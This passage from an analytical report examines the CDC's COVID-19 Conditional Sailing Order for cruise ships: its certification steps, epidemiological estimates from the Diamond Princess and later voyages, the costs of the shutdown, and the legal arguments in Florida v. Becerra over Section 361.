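After the simulation, the operator applied for the certificate. Under the order, it was supposed to apply at least 60 days before it planned to carry passengers. The senior officers who had signed the port agreement also had to sign the application. They certified that the company had protected its crew, adopted the CDC's health standards and put enough medical staff and equipment on board to handle a severe outbreak. A false statement could lead to criminal charges.

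The CDC could grant a company's application for a certificate, refuse it or put it on hold while asking for more information. It could also limit the number of passengers, the route or the ports of call. Even after granting a certificate, the CDC could suspend or revoke it for reasons that affected cruise travel as a whole, so a company could lose its certificate without breaking a rule. The company could appeal to the CDC's Director, but only on grounds specific to that company.

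A certified ship could then make voyages of at most seven days. Before accepting a booking, the company had to warn the customer that an outbreak would end the cruise early and might delay the journey home. It had to test everyone on the day they boarded and the day they left the ship. If the number of cases reached a threshold that the CDC would set, the ship had to return to port. The company then had to cancel the ship's next voyages until the CDC allowed them again. It also had to get passengers home without using commercial transport, unless the CDC's instructions allowed otherwise.

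### What the CDC left for later

The order refers to further "technical instructions" at almost every step. It set no date by which the CDC had to write them.

| Step | In the October order | Main details added later | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew testing | All crew within 60 days, then weekly | More types of test; testing intervals by colour code | December 2020 and 2 April 2021 |
| Port agreements | Hospitals, housing, number of ships | Detailed terms; vaccination plans | 2 April 2021 |
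| Simulated voyage | Volunteers, activities to rehearse, tests | Number of volunteers, length, case thresholds | 5 May 2021 |
| Certificate | Contents of the application; 60 days' notice | Application form | 5 May 2021 |
| Restricted voyages | Seven-day limit; tests at start and end | Rules for screening passengers | 14 and 18 May 2021 |

Companies could start testing their crews at once, but they waited five months, until April, for instructions on the port agreements. Industry sources told Seatrade Cruise News that by then the CDC had passed on much of the material verbally, and that companies had made arrangements with hospitals ashore.

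The CDC's instructions of 2 April cut the time a ship needed to go from red to green from 28 days to 14, because ships could now test more often, according to Cruise Business' *CDC Issues Next Phase of the Conditional Sail Order*. They also required daily instead of weekly reports of illness. The CDC still gave no date for the return of passengers, as Lincoln Daily News' *CDC updates guidance to cruise ship industry, urges vaccinations* noted.

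Florida sued six days later. It argued that no company had begun a simulated voyage by April, and that more than 20 percent of cruise lines were still in the first phase, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Florida v. Becerra* (2021). Those lines already had the rules for that phase. Most lines had finished it, so they were waiting for the CDC to publish the remaining instructions before they could hold a simulated voyage.

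### The complaint about zero risk

By April, CLIA was no longer optimistic. In a statement carried by Travel Agent Central's *CLIA Responds Negatively to CDC's 2nd Phase Technical Guidance*, it called the new requirements "unduly burdensome, largely unworkable" and complained that they seemed to reflect "a zero-risk objective". It argued that every other part of the US economy only had to reduce the risk of COVID-19. Some companies threatened to move their ships out of the United States unless they got a clearer path to sailing.

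The charge was wrong if taken literally, because the CDC's case thresholds in May allowed a simulated voyage to continue after a few infections. The CDC also had a serious reason to treat cruise ships differently from other businesses, since crews could carry infection from one voyage to the next.

CLIA had a better case on vaccines. The October order was premised on the lack of an authorised vaccine, and its main evidence of rapid spread came from the Diamond Princess, where nobody was vaccinated. By April the companies could plan for vaccinated crews and passengers. Seatrade Cruise News reported disappointment that the CDC only recommended vaccination and did not treat it as a fundamental change. The CDC had a reason for caution, since new variants might make the vaccines less effective, and it told ports to allow for this. That was a reason to keep some precautions, but it did not justify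 applying the same procedure to vaccinated and unvaccinated ships.

Within weeks the CDC moved some way towards the industry's position. From 12 April, senior officials met cruise companies twice a week. In a letter of 28 April, the CDC (2021) acknowledged that cruising "will never be a zero-risk activity" and committed itself to a return of passengers by mid-summer. It also loosened the port agreements:

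- Neighbouring ports could share one agreement, so that a port with few hospital beds could rely on another's.
- Hospitals no longer had to guarantee beds. They could agree to take patients from the ship if they had space.
- Ports could plan for less housing if infected passengers were able to drive home.
- An ordinary hotel room with its own thermostat would meet the requirement for separate ventilation.

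The CDC also now described the notice periods, 30 days for a simulated voyage and 60 for a certificate, as guidelines, and promised to answer within five business days. The October order had put both periods in footnotes and used the word "should", but companies had good reason to allow for them in their plans. An operator that applied for a simulated voyage on 5 May and observed both periods could not have carried passengers before August, so the mid-summer target depended on this change.

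Levin and Palmeri (2021) reported in *Cruise companies celebrate new CDC guidelines as industry looks to resume voyage* that cruise companies reacted with relief. But after the CDC published its next instructions on 5 May, one executive still seriously doubted that ships could sail from the United States that summer.

### Skipping the simulated voyage

The letter of 28 April also let an operator skip the simulated voyage if it certified that 98 percent of the crew were fully vaccinated and submitted a plan to ensure that at least 95 percent of passengers on its cruises were too. On the example ship, that meant at least 980 of the 1,000 crew, and no more than 100 unvaccinated passengers if all 2,000 places were taken. Children aged 12 and under counted towards the passenger total, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. A cruise line that carried many families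 would have found the 95 percent hard to reach.

The CDC let a ship skip the simulated voyage, which tested how well a company handled infections, if nearly everyone on board was vaccinated. The operator still needed port agreements and a certificate, but it saved the time and expense of recruiting volunteers and running a cruise without paying passengers.

On 5 May, just over six months after issuing the order, the CDC published the instructions for simulated voyages, an operations manual and the certificate application. The CDC (2021) announced that companies now had everything they needed to start. Its answer to Florida's request for an injunction was due in court the same day. The CDC kept revising the manual, adding rules on 14 May for screening passengers before restricted voyages. On 18 May it clarified that passengers needed a test at the end of a cruise only if the cruise lasted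 more than four nights.

### How far the ships had got by June

By 4 June 2021, few ships were close to sailing. The court put the number of eligible ships at about 59. Of these, 22 had CDC-approved port agreements, and nine had dates for simulated voyages, most in July or August. Only two had certificates, and both had used the vaccination option.

One of the two ships could carry passengers from 26 June and the other from 25 July. Passenger cruises from US ports resumed in June. The Conditional Sailing Order stayed binding in Florida until 23 July, according to the CDC, so the first cruises still sailed under its rules.

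The first two simulated voyages were due to begin on 20 June, six days before the first certified ship could sail. The CDC had designed these voyages to find weaknesses before paying passengers came back, but they started too late for the agency to learn much before the first cruise.

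## What did the shutdown achieve, and what did it cost?

Between mid-March 2020 and June 2021, large cruise ships carried almost no passengers in US waters. The CDC's orders prevented infections and cost companies income only by stopping voyages that would otherwise have gone ahead. There were few such voyages in March 2020 and many more by spring 2021.

### What would have sailed without the orders?

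Most companies had already stopped sailing voluntarily in March 2020, and any that wanted to continue would have had trouble finding ports. Many countries closed their borders and turned cruise ships away that spring, according to *Prevention and Control of COVID-19 Pandemic on International Cruise Ships*, and the last infected ship still carrying passengers, the Artania, did not reach its home port until 8 June. On 17 March the CDC advised travellers to avoid all cruises, which would have put off customers even without an order.

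The virus had already spread widely through the fleet before the shutdown. The CDC linked 32 voyages with US ports of call to a case of COVID-19, and 22 of them began between 1 and 15 March. On 13 of the 32, an infected traveller had symptoms on board. For the other 19, symptoms began after the voyage, so those travellers may have caught the virus elsewhere. Another two weeks of normal sailing would probably have produced at least as many voyages with cases. The industry's own suspension prevented most of these, and the order prevented any that the remaining companies would have added.

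CLIA's members continued their pause through the summer. A small number of cruises ran in Europe. *Re-Starting the Cruise Sector during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Greece* (Anagnostopoulos, Kourentis and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Greek island port, which it calls Port A, received 24 cruise calls in 2020, down from 204 the year before. Without the orders, US ports might have received similarly few cruise calls, mostly from operators outside CLIA. But CLIA's members gave up little by promising to stay in port while the CDC was likely to extend the ban anyway, and some might have promised less if the CDC had left the decision to them.

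The orders mattered more from November 2020, because CLIA's pause had ended and companies were preparing to return. By spring 2021 they were pressing the CDC to let them sail. Traffic at Port A suggests what they might have done if the CDC had let them. Between May and December 2021, 23 ships made 118 calls there, more than half the 2019 total.

The orders probably stopped the most cruises in their last few months, when vaccines were making each cruise less dangerous. They may have prevented the most illness earlier, in the winter of 2020–21, when few passengers could have been vaccinated and US infections were very high. That depends on how many companies would have sailed that winter, which nobody knows.

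### The Diamond Princess models

Researchers have mostly used the Diamond Princess to estimate how severe an outbreak on a cruise ship could be. *A review of COVID-19 transmission dynamics and clinical outcomes on cruise ships* (Willebrand, Pischel and colleagues, 2022) included 39 scientific papers on outbreaks before October 2020, and 30 of those papers involved that ship. Japan confined the ship's passengers to their cabins for 14 days from 5 February 2020 and moved people who tested positive to hospital. Several studies estimated what would have happened without these measures, or if everyone had left the ship sooner.

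Rocklöv, Sjödin and Wilder-Smith (2020), in *COVID-19 outbreak on the Diamond Princess cruise ship*, used a standard epidemic model that moves people through four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or removed. In this model,

new infections per day = β × I × S/N

where I is the number of infectious people, S/N is the share of people aboard who can still catch the virus, and β is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible. Multiplying β by the number of days a person stays infectious gives the basic reproduction number, the number of people one case infects at the start of an outbreak.

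In the model fitted to the daily case reports, the transmission rate, β, was 1.48 before the quarantine and people stayed infectious for ten days. This gives a reproduction number of 14.8, which the CDC cited in its October order. Confining the passengers cut β by 70 percent, to 0.44, and moving patients to hospital shortened the infectious period aboard to four days. Together, these measures reduced the reproduction number to about 1.8.

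In the model, 2,920 of the 3,700 people would have been infected by 19 February without either measure. With both, the figure was 613, close to the 619 cases Japan had reported. The measures therefore prevented an estimated 2,307 cases by that date. But each case was still infecting more than one other person, and Rocklöv and colleagues warned that the benefit would have shrunk substantially if people had stayed aboard longer.

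They also estimated that evacuating everyone on 3 February would have sent 76 people ashore while incubating the virus, compared with 246 on 19 February. *Systematic Review on Outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2 on Cruise, Navy and Cargo Ships* (Kordsmeyer, Mojtahedzadeh and colleagues, 2021) gives the 76 as the total number of infections after an early evacuation, but that figure excludes people who were already infectious that day and anyone the evacuees would have infected at home. An early evacuation would have worked only if the passengers' home countries had quarantined them properly.

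Other models also predict that an unchecked outbreak would have infected most people on the ship. *The Bayesian Susceptible-Exposed-Infected-Recovered model for the outbreak of COVID-19* estimates a total of 3,128 infections by early March, even with a much lower reproduction number of 5.7. Nishiura (2020), in *Backcalculating the Incidence of Infection with COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess*, fitted a growth curve to the cases whose symptoms had begun by 4 February and projected it forward. He predicted that without the quarantine there would have been 1,373 cases among passengers with an infected cabin-mate and 766 among the rest, compared with actual figures of 102 and 47.

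Nishiura's projection of 2,139 cases is too high. It counts only people with symptoms, and Emery, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *The contribution of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections to transmission on the Diamond Princess*, estimated that 74 percent of infections on the ship never caused symptoms. At that rate, 2,139 cases would imply more than 8,000 infections on a ship with 3,711 people. In an alternative calculation, they put the share at 42 percent for passengers alone, which would still imply about 1,000 more infected passengers than the ship carried. The quarantine clearly helped, but early growth on a ship is a poor basis for predicting the final total.

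Emery and colleagues also estimated that about 1,304 people caught the virus, and that 53 percent of these infections had gone undetected when the passengers left. The estimated total depends on whom the Japanese authorities chose to test, and it ranged from about 1,050 to 2,100 under different assumptions. *Estimating the asymptomatic proportion of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) cases* (Mizumoto, Kagaya and colleagues, 2020) had put the asymptomatic share at only 17.9 percent, but it used data on people who had tested positive, and many people without symptoms had recovered before anyone tested them. If the higher estimate is more accurate, a cruise line that relied on passengers to report symptoms would have missed most infections.

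The researchers disagree most about how fast the virus spread. Kordsmeyer and colleagues found estimates of the initial reproduction number ranging from 2.28 to 14.8. Emery and colleagues estimated 9.3, while the main estimates in *Taking account of asymptomatic infections* lie between about 3.2 and 4.4. The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how many infected people boarded. Rocklöv and colleagues assumed that a single passenger had brought the virus aboard, and acknowledged that a second would have lowered their estimate. If the lower estimates are right, a long outbreak could still infect most people on a ship, but far fewer would catch the virus during a one-week cruise.

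Timing mattered as much as the choice of measure. *Mechanistic transmission modeling of COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess cruise ship* (Azimi, Keshavarz and colleagues, 2021) tested 21,600 combinations of assumptions about how the virus behaved and kept the 132 that closely matched the reported cases. In these, 58 percent of transmission occurred before the quarantine began. Afterwards the reproduction number fell from 3.8 to 0.1, although *Use of US Public Health Travel Restrictions during COVID-19 Outbreak* notes that crew and cabin-mates remained at risk. In *A Network Dynamics Model for the Transmission of COVID-19 in Diamond Princess*, isolation after the first ten infections prevented only 65 of 1,445 cases, whereas earlier evacuation lowered the total. These findings support the CDC's decision to stop people boarding in March 2020 instead of waiting to quarantine infected ships.

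### Cruises in other countries

The Diamond Princess was an extreme case. Willebrand and colleagues found that 79 of the world's 354 ocean cruise ships had at least one case before October 2020, across 104 voyages. The median affected voyage had three cases, or 0.2 percent of the people aboard. The mean was 3.7 percent because a few outbreaks were very large. Nine voyages had more than 100 cases each, and 27 had at least one death.

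The median is probably too low, since few ships tested widely. Willebrand and colleagues could find the number of tests for only 18 voyages. On the six voyages where everyone took a test, the median share infected was 37 percent. But health authorities were more likely to test a whole ship if they already suspected a serious outbreak, so that figure doesn't represent an ordinary cruise either.

Three voyages show what sailing on in March 2020 could lead to:

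- The Ruby Princess set out on 8 March with about 3,800 people. The voyage led to 907 cases and 29 deaths.
- The Ovation of the Seas set out on 12 March with about 5,300 people, and 109 caught the virus.
- The Greg Mortimer set out on 15 March, a day after the US order. Of the 217 people on board, 128 caught the virus and one died.

Health authorities identified the first two outbreaks in Sydney and the third in Montevideo. The CDC's order applied only to ships carrying 250 or more people. The Greg Mortimer carried fewer, so a similar ship could probably have sailed from the United States despite the order.

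Sending the passengers home did not end the outbreaks. Only crew were aboard on 37 of the 104 voyages, and four of the nine largest outbreaks occurred on those voyages. The Celebrity Apex, in France, had 284 cases among its 1,440 crew, and 48 of the 69 crew on the Celebrity Flora tested positive.

By the second half of 2020, ships in Europe were sailing with tests and other precautions. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues used reports from ports and voluntary reports from cruise lines to estimate that there was about one case per 1,000 passengers and crew that year. Some ships still had outbreaks, including one on the MS Roald Amundsen in Norway that the CDC cited in its September order.

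An average like this can obscure the risk of a rare, large outbreak. At one case per 1,000 people, a ship carrying 3,000 people a week would have about three cases per voyage, or 195 over 15 months. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues also estimated that 130 to 210 people would catch the virus on an eight-day cruise in the worst case, where ten infected people get through screening and nobody takes proper precautions. A single bad voyage could therefore cause as many infections as more than a year of ordinary ones, so a few months without an outbreak would be weak evidence that cruising was safe.

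Results were better in 2021, when ships brought 119,930 passengers to Port A between May and December, with 29 recorded cases and no outbreak. This was about one case per 4,100 passengers, though the port relied largely on what ships declared on arrival and would have missed infections that appeared later in a voyage. The port had worked out in advance how many patients its hospitals and isolation hotels could take, and when it would consider stopping ships from calling.

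Vaccination did not rule out large outbreaks. *Extensive Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Delta Variant among Vaccinated Persons* describes a seven-day river cruise in the Netherlands. Passengers had to show proof of vaccination, recent infection or a negative test, and the crew had all tested negative. But two passengers from the previous cruise had stayed aboard without being tested. The ship also sailed even though the company had learned the day before departure that someone else from that cruise was infected.

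These voyages are only a rough guide to what US ships would have done without the No Sail Order. The European ships followed detailed public guidance, while US ships would have had no comparable rules until the CDC or the industry wrote some. The CDC could have learned from the European restart that a regulated return was possible in 2020, but not that an unregulated one would have been safe.

### Infections after the US restart

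US cruises restarted as the Delta variant was spreading. New cases in the country rose from 19,000 a day on 1 July 2021 to over 150,000 on 31 August. From 26 June to 21 October, the CDC received reports of 1,359 confirmed cases from ships following the Conditional Sailing Order. That count excludes passengers who tested positive before boarding and new crew who tested positive before or during their quarantine. The CDC described six outbreaks without naming the ships:

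| Ship | Period in 2021 | Confirmed cases | Passengers vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two voyages around 24 July | 21 | 96.4–97.5% |
| B | 24 July to 28 August | 58 | 96.8–97.7% |
| C | 29 to 31 July | 15 | 97% on average |
| D | 26 July to 6 August | 7 | 96.8–97.7% |
| E | Four voyages, 19 August to 7 September | 105 | 97% on average |
| F | Four voyages, 21 August to 7 September | 112 | 100% |

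Nearly all the crew on these ships were also vaccinated. The six ships accounted for 318 cases, just under a quarter of the total.

Few people became seriously ill. The ships reported 49 hospitalisations and 38 medical evacuations for COVID-19 or similar illness over almost four months, and their medical centres were never overwhelmed. The CDC thought vaccination was the likely reason. One fully vaccinated passenger on Ship F tested negative three days before the cruise, boarded with symptoms but denied having them, and died three days later. The cruise line then had to trace more than 30 close contacts, partly by reviewing security footage and data from wearable devices.

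The CDC did not publish the number of passengers, so these figures cannot give an infection rate to compare with the European ones. They are also weak evidence of whether the order helped. The order was no longer binding in Florida from 23 July, so ships under compulsory rules could have been usefully compared with ships under voluntary ones, but the CDC reported one total for both groups.

The figures stop in October, so they leave out that winter's Omicron wave, which began while the order was still in force outside Florida. The CDC had extended the order partly because it expected another winter surge.

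### Why the orders' own effect is hard to measure

No study appears to have isolated the effect of the CDC's orders. Doing so is difficult mainly because the No Sail Order and the industry's own suspension largely coincided. The CDC also stopped all large ships in US waters at once, so no similar ships were sailing from US ports for comparison.

Comparisons of ships in other countries tend not to measure the effect of a ban on sailing. *Interventional Study of Nonpharmaceutical Measures to Prevent COVID-19 Aboard Cruise Ships* compares infections on 11 ships between July and November 2021 with those in communities across the European Union. Passengers on two of the ships did not have to wear masks or keep their distance. The design can help measure the effect of those two precautions, but not of a ban, since all 11 ships were sailing.

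The records are also poor. *Surveillance of infectious-disease outbreaks on cruise ships* (Exadaktylos, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is still no global register of these outbreaks, and that whether an outbreak is recorded at all depends largely on the port. Willebrand and colleagues had to rely on news articles for 74 of their 79 ships. Infections among the families and neighbours of returning passengers are even harder to count, although preventing them was one of the CDC's main reasons for acting.

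### What the suspension cost

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues cite an estimate that the suspension of cruises cost the world economy $50 billion in lost activity in 2020. Europe lost 215,800 jobs and more than €7 billion in wages. The $50 billion is only about a third of the industry's normal annual output, which CLIA had put at over $150 billion. That seems low for a business that had stopped by mid-March, and the estimate may cover only part of the year.

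Most of this loss would have occurred without the CDC. In Greece, where the CDC had no authority, receipts from cruise passengers fell 98 percent between 2019 and 2020, according to the Bank of Greece's survey data. The US orders may have kept some American customers and ships away, but they cannot account for a drop that large.

The rules for restarting added costs. The White House office that reviews federal regulations determined that the October 2021 extension, if it counted as a rule, would be "major", a category mainly for rules that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. By then, cruise operators had bought testing equipment and obtained port agreements for all 83 ships under the order. The equipment was about the size of a desktop printer and fitted into a ship's existing medical centre, so it was a small expense compared with months without passengers.

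Companies were more doubtful about the port agreements. When the CDC asked for opinions on the extension, it received only 15 responses, 11 of them from the industry. Most of those 11 did not think the agreements had helped cruises resume, although they were divided over individual parts, such as medical care and housing. Health departments and ports had earlier told the CDC that they valued emergency planning. The agreements were costly for the companies mainly because negotiating them took time when ships could have been earning money.

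### Separating the pandemic from the orders

Ships could call at Port A without the CDC's permission, so its passenger numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss at US ports was due to the orders. Port A received less than 6.5 percent of its 2019 passenger total in 2020, and 39 percent of that total between May and December 2021. A US port might have kept similar shares without the orders.

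Suppose a US port normally handled 1,000 cruise passengers a month. From April 2020 to June 2021 it would normally have handled 15,000, but under the orders it received almost none. Port A's figures do not cover January to April 2021, so the example uses its 2020 share as the low estimate for those months and its 2021 share as the high estimate.

| Period | Normal passengers | Passengers without the orders |
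|---|---|---|
| April–October 2020 (No Sail Order) | 7,000 | 455 |
| November–December 2020 (Conditional Sailing Order) | 2,000 | 130 |
| January–April 2021 (Conditional Sailing Order) | 4,000 | 260 to 1,560 |
| May–June 2021 (Conditional Sailing Order) | 2,000 | 780 |
| Total | 15,000 | 1,625 to 2,925 |

On these assumptions, the orders caused the port to lose between 1,625 and 2,925 passengers, or 11 to 20 percent of the total loss. The pandemic, including other governments' restrictions and the industry's own caution, would have kept the rest away. If income falls in line with passenger numbers, the orders were responsible for the same share of the port's lost income.

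The true share could be outside this range. Port A is a summer destination, while the Caribbean is busiest in winter, so a Florida port had more to lose between January and April. But 39 percent is probably too high for May and June 2021, when cruises in Greece were only starting again. The split would also differ for a cruise company, which could earn some money by moving its ships abroad, an option that dock workers and hotels in US ports did not have.

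The example also suggests that the Conditional Sailing Order kept far more passengers from cruising than the No Sail Order did. It accounts for 72 to 84 percent of the passengers lost to the two orders, although the CDC had written it to bring cruises back. The No Sail Order accounts for fewer because cruise lines would have had little business during most of its term even without it.

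## Did the law allow the CDC to do this?

Florida's lawsuit, *Florida v. Becerra*, challenged the Conditional Sailing Order of 30 October 2020 (State of Florida, 2021). The No Sail Orders had expired five months before the state sued. The court therefore never ruled on whether the CDC could lawfully stop the industry in March 2020, although much of its reasoning applies to that stop too.

Judge Steven Merryday, who heard the case in Tampa, sided with Florida on 18 June 2021 in a 124-page opinion. Because Florida had asked for a preliminary injunction, on the law he had to decide only whether the state was likely to win. He concluded that the order went beyond both Section 361 and the CDC's own regulations. He added that if Section 361 gave the CDC the power the agency claimed, the statute was unconstitutional.

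### Two readings of Section 361

The main dispute was over how the first two sentences of Section 361 relate to each other. The first gives health officials broad power to make the regulations they judge necessary to prevent the spread of disease. The second lists ways to carry out those regulations, from inspection and fumigation to the destruction of infected articles, and ends with "and other measures".

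The CDC read "other measures" to mean whatever its Director judged necessary. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the agency's lawyer named two limits at a hearing in May 2021. The CDC had to find that there was a risk of the disease spreading between states or countries and that the measure was necessary to control it. The agency also argued that its power went well beyond fumigation because later parts of Section 361 allow officials to detain people.

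Florida read "other measures" to mean measures like the ones on the list. In its *Emergency Application to Vacate the Eleventh Circuit's Stay of the Preliminary Injunction*, the Florida Attorney General's Office argued that the CDC's reading would also make neighbouring sections of the Act pointless. One section lets the government keep out people and goods from particular countries, and in wartime another lets it examine people who might infect the armed forces. Congress would hardly have needed either if Section 361 already allowed any necessary measure.

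Under both the CDC's and Florida's readings of the law, the CDC could inspect a ship that reached Miami with a sick passenger, disinfect it and hold it for a time. They disagreed about ships with nobody ill on board. The CDC claimed that if similar ships had had outbreaks, it could keep such a ship from carrying passengers until the owner met a long list of conditions. Florida argued that it could not, because nothing suggested that this particular ship was infected.

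### The history of federal quarantine

In its trial brief, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the CDC traced federal quarantine law to 1796. That year, after a yellow fever outbreak, Congress let the President direct federal officers to help states enforce their quarantines. Congress created a federal inspection system for ships in 1799, and in 1893 it allowed federal regulations where state rules fell short. The CDC argued that the 1944 Act "consolidates and codifies" this authority.

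Merryday gave the states a much larger role in this history. He wrote that they ran quarantine for about a hundred years while the federal government assisted them. The federal Marine Hospital Service mainly cared for sick sailors until the 1870s. Congress first gave federal officials their own quarantine powers in 1878, but forbade them to interfere with state rules.

Federal officers gradually took over the quarantine stations outside ports, where arriving ships had to anchor for inspection. A ship that passed received pratique, or permission to enter the port. One that first needed a specific treatment, such as cargo fumigation, received provisional pratique. Officers avoided detaining ships, and when they did detain one, it was almost always for the incubation period of the disease, typically five to 20 days.

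The quarantine system shrank in the twentieth century. From 1937, ships could report the health of those aboard by radio and skip the inspection. The number of quarantine stations in the country fell from 55 in 1967 to seven by 1995, then rose to 20 after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Merryday concluded that neither the CDC nor its predecessors had ever detained a whole industry's fleet, or held any ship for more than 15 months. He took this as a reason to doubt that Congress had given the agency such a power in 1944.

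He was right that the CDC had no precedent for a restriction this long, but some of his examples were broader than his summary of them. In the late nineteenth century the Surgeon General temporarily barred ships coming from cholera-infected districts unless they had a certificate of disinfection. He also declared a 20-day quarantine, under state laws, for all ships carrying immigrants from any foreign port. Both measures applied to whole classes of ships, whether or not anyone had found infection on a particular ship. The cholera certificate looks like a distant forerunner of the CDC's sailing certificate, though it was far easier to get.

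The Conditional Sailing Order had been in place for less than eight of the 15 months when Merryday ruled. The No Sail Orders and the industry's own suspension accounted for the rest.

The government appealed in July. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Time-Sensitive Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and Administrative Stay* (2021) denied that the order had detained any ships, since they "have been and remain free to sail". This was true only in the sense that a ship could leave for another country. It could not take paying passengers from an American port without a certificate, which was close to a ban for a company whose customers boarded in Miami.

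### Reading "other measures" by the words beside it

Merryday relied on several canons, or rules of thumb for interpreting statutes. Under *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to those on the list. Under *noscitur a sociis* ("known by its companions"), an unclear word takes its meaning from the words around it. Courts also try to give every word in a statute some effect. Merryday reasoned that Congress had no reason to mention inspection or fumigation if the CDC could do anything it thought necessary.

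The CDC replied that the text was plain and that the court didn't need canons of interpretation to read it. It also had a reasonable answer to the objection that its reading made the list of measures redundant. Several of the measures intrude on private property, and Congress may have named them to make clear that officials could go that far. A federal court in Louisiana had already read the list this way, as a sign of how broad the power was. But that answer does not explain why Congress also named mild measures such as sanitation.

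The CDC also had a fallback argument, which its lawyers stressed on appeal. Even if "other measures" had to resemble those listed in the statute, they argued, the order qualified because it relied on ordinary ways of controlling disease, such as testing, quarantine and isolation. Merryday accepted that a few requirements, including reporting illness and cleaning parts of the ship, resembled the listed measures. He objected to four others: the onboard laboratory, changes to ventilation, the long wait for the CDC's instructions, and the vaccination levels that let a ship skip the simulated voyage.

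Comparing the main requirements with the statute one at a time gives a mixed result:

| Requirement | Closest measure in Section 361 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting illness, cleaning the ship | Inspection and sanitation | Good; Merryday accepted it |
| Testing crew and passengers | Inspection | Fairly good, though it applies to people |
| Isolating infected people | Detention of individuals | Good for people arriving from abroad |
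| Simulated voyage | Inspection | Loose; it tests procedures |
| Agreements with hospitals and hotels | None | Poor |
| No passengers without a certificate | None on the list | Poor for a ship with no sign of infection |

Two of Merryday's objections were weak. The "laboratory" was a small testing unit, and 59 of the 65 ships under the order had one by early July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The vaccination levels were optional, because a company could hold a simulated voyage instead.

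The CDC therefore had a stronger legal case for the individual requirements than the opinion suggests. The rule that a ship had to meet all of them before operating commercially, even with no known infection aboard, was harder to defend.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. Merryday cited two Supreme Court cases. In 2000 the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco under its existing statute. In 2014 it advised scepticism when an agency claims to find a new power over "a significant portion of the American economy" in an old law. Section 361 was 77 years old, and nobody had used it to regulate a multi-billion-dollar industry in such detail.

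The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida also cited the CDC's statement that the order would be a "major rule" if it counted as a rule. This is weak evidence, since many ordinary regulations are major rules. The doctrine has no clear threshold. Cruising was important to Florida, where about 159,000 people relied on it for work, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office, but it was a much smaller part of the national economy than, for example, rental housing.

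Federal officials had imposed health conditions on arriving ships for over a century, so the CDC could also argue that its order was new mainly in scale and length.

The biggest weakness in the agency's case was that its reading of the law extended far beyond cruises. At the May hearing, its lawyer maintained that the CDC could shut down the airline industry indefinitely if it made the two required findings. The lawyer claimed the same power over transportation in general, subject to a court's review of whether the decision was arbitrary. Even a judge who did not think cruises were vital to the economy could doubt that Congress had meant to allow this.

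### Is a ship an "article"?

Section 361 allows officials to destroy "animals or articles" that they find to be dangerously infected. The CDC argued that a cruise ship was an article and that the statute therefore covered ships directly. It reasoned that if it could destroy an infected ship, it could certainly take the milder step of setting conditions for one.

Merryday thought this absurd. In ordinary English, he wrote, an article is a particular object or item, which excludes a fleet of 40,000-ton ships. One of the CDC's own regulations supports him, because it refers to an arriving "carrier or article or thing on board the carrier", which treats the ship and the articles as different things. In the 1890s, the government's list of suspect articles consisted of rags, furs, feathers, bedding and similar items.

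He was probably right that a ship is not an "article", but this matters less than he suggested. Earlier in the opinion, he had explained that the phrase about infected animals and articles grammatically applies only to "destruction", so inspection, disinfection and the other measures do not depend on it. The CDC was not trying to destroy any ships, so it did not need them to count as articles.

Merryday's next step has the same problem. He concluded from the words "found to be so infected" that Section 361 allows officials to regulate only an infected or infecting item. Other courts had reached the same conclusion in cases about evictions. But he had already written that inspection and the other measures require no finding of infection, and inspection could hardly require one, since officials inspect a ship to learn whether it is infected. He did not explain how his conclusion fitted with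 his own account of the grammar.

### Is a moored ship an "arriving carrier"?

The CDC relied most heavily on its power to grant controlled free pratique, the conditional port clearance in 42 CFR 71.31. The agency conceded that this regulation and 42 CFR 71.32(b) apply only to an "arriving carrier". Judge Merryday answered that ships moored in American ports for more than 15 months were plainly not arriving. The CDC replied that they would arrive at the end of their next cruise. He called this circular, because the order stopped the ships from leaving with passengers.

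His description did not fit many of the ships. Only 31 of the ships in US waters in April 2020 were still there by late September. In April 2021 there were 59 ships in US waters, according to *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. So at least 28 of them must have entered or returned after April 2020, and the CDC could have treated each one as an arriving carrier when it came in.

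The charge of circularity was also somewhat unfair, because each cruise would end with an arrival from abroad, and by then it would be too late to test the crew before passengers boarded. Even the Florida Attorney General's Office accepted that the CDC could tell a ship "ahead of time" what it had to do to avoid detention.

But setting a condition for a ship's return is different from banning its departure. To connect the two, the CDC relied on its definition of free pratique, which includes permission to "begin operation". Merryday read this as permission to begin operations at the port after arriving, which fits the rest of the definition better than permission to start a new cruise.

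Merryday had a stronger objection based on the wording of 71.31(b), which lets the CDC hold a ship only until the ship completes "the measures outlined in this part", meaning Part 71 of the regulations. Those measures include medical examinations, collecting contact details and disinfecting cargo, but Part 71 does not mention simulated voyages or contracts with hotels. The CDC's best reply was that 71.32(b), which is in the same part, also allows "other related measures". The argument then depended again on how closely a measure must resemble the others listed with it. Merryday also pointed out that no regulation could give the CDC more power than the statute did.

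The CDC relied on 42 CFR 70.2, which covers disease that spreads between states, for ships that were not arriving. The regulation was little help because it adds a condition to the power in Section 361 but authorizes no new measures.

The 1944 Act contains another tool that might suit ships better, the bill of health. This was a document in which an American consul described the health conditions on a ship leaving a foreign port. The CDC's regulations no longer require ships to carry one. Misrahi (2023), in *All Hands on Deck*, proposed new regulations that would make a ship's operator obtain a bill of health and comply with its terms. Misrahi, a government lawyer who works on CDC matters but was writing in a personal capacity, also suggested that Congress amend Section 361 to clarify the CDC's powers over ships. A bill of health would give the CDC a clearer basis for setting conditions on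 voyages from abroad, but it would not obviously allow the agency to stop a cruise from leaving a US port such as Miami.

### The eviction cases

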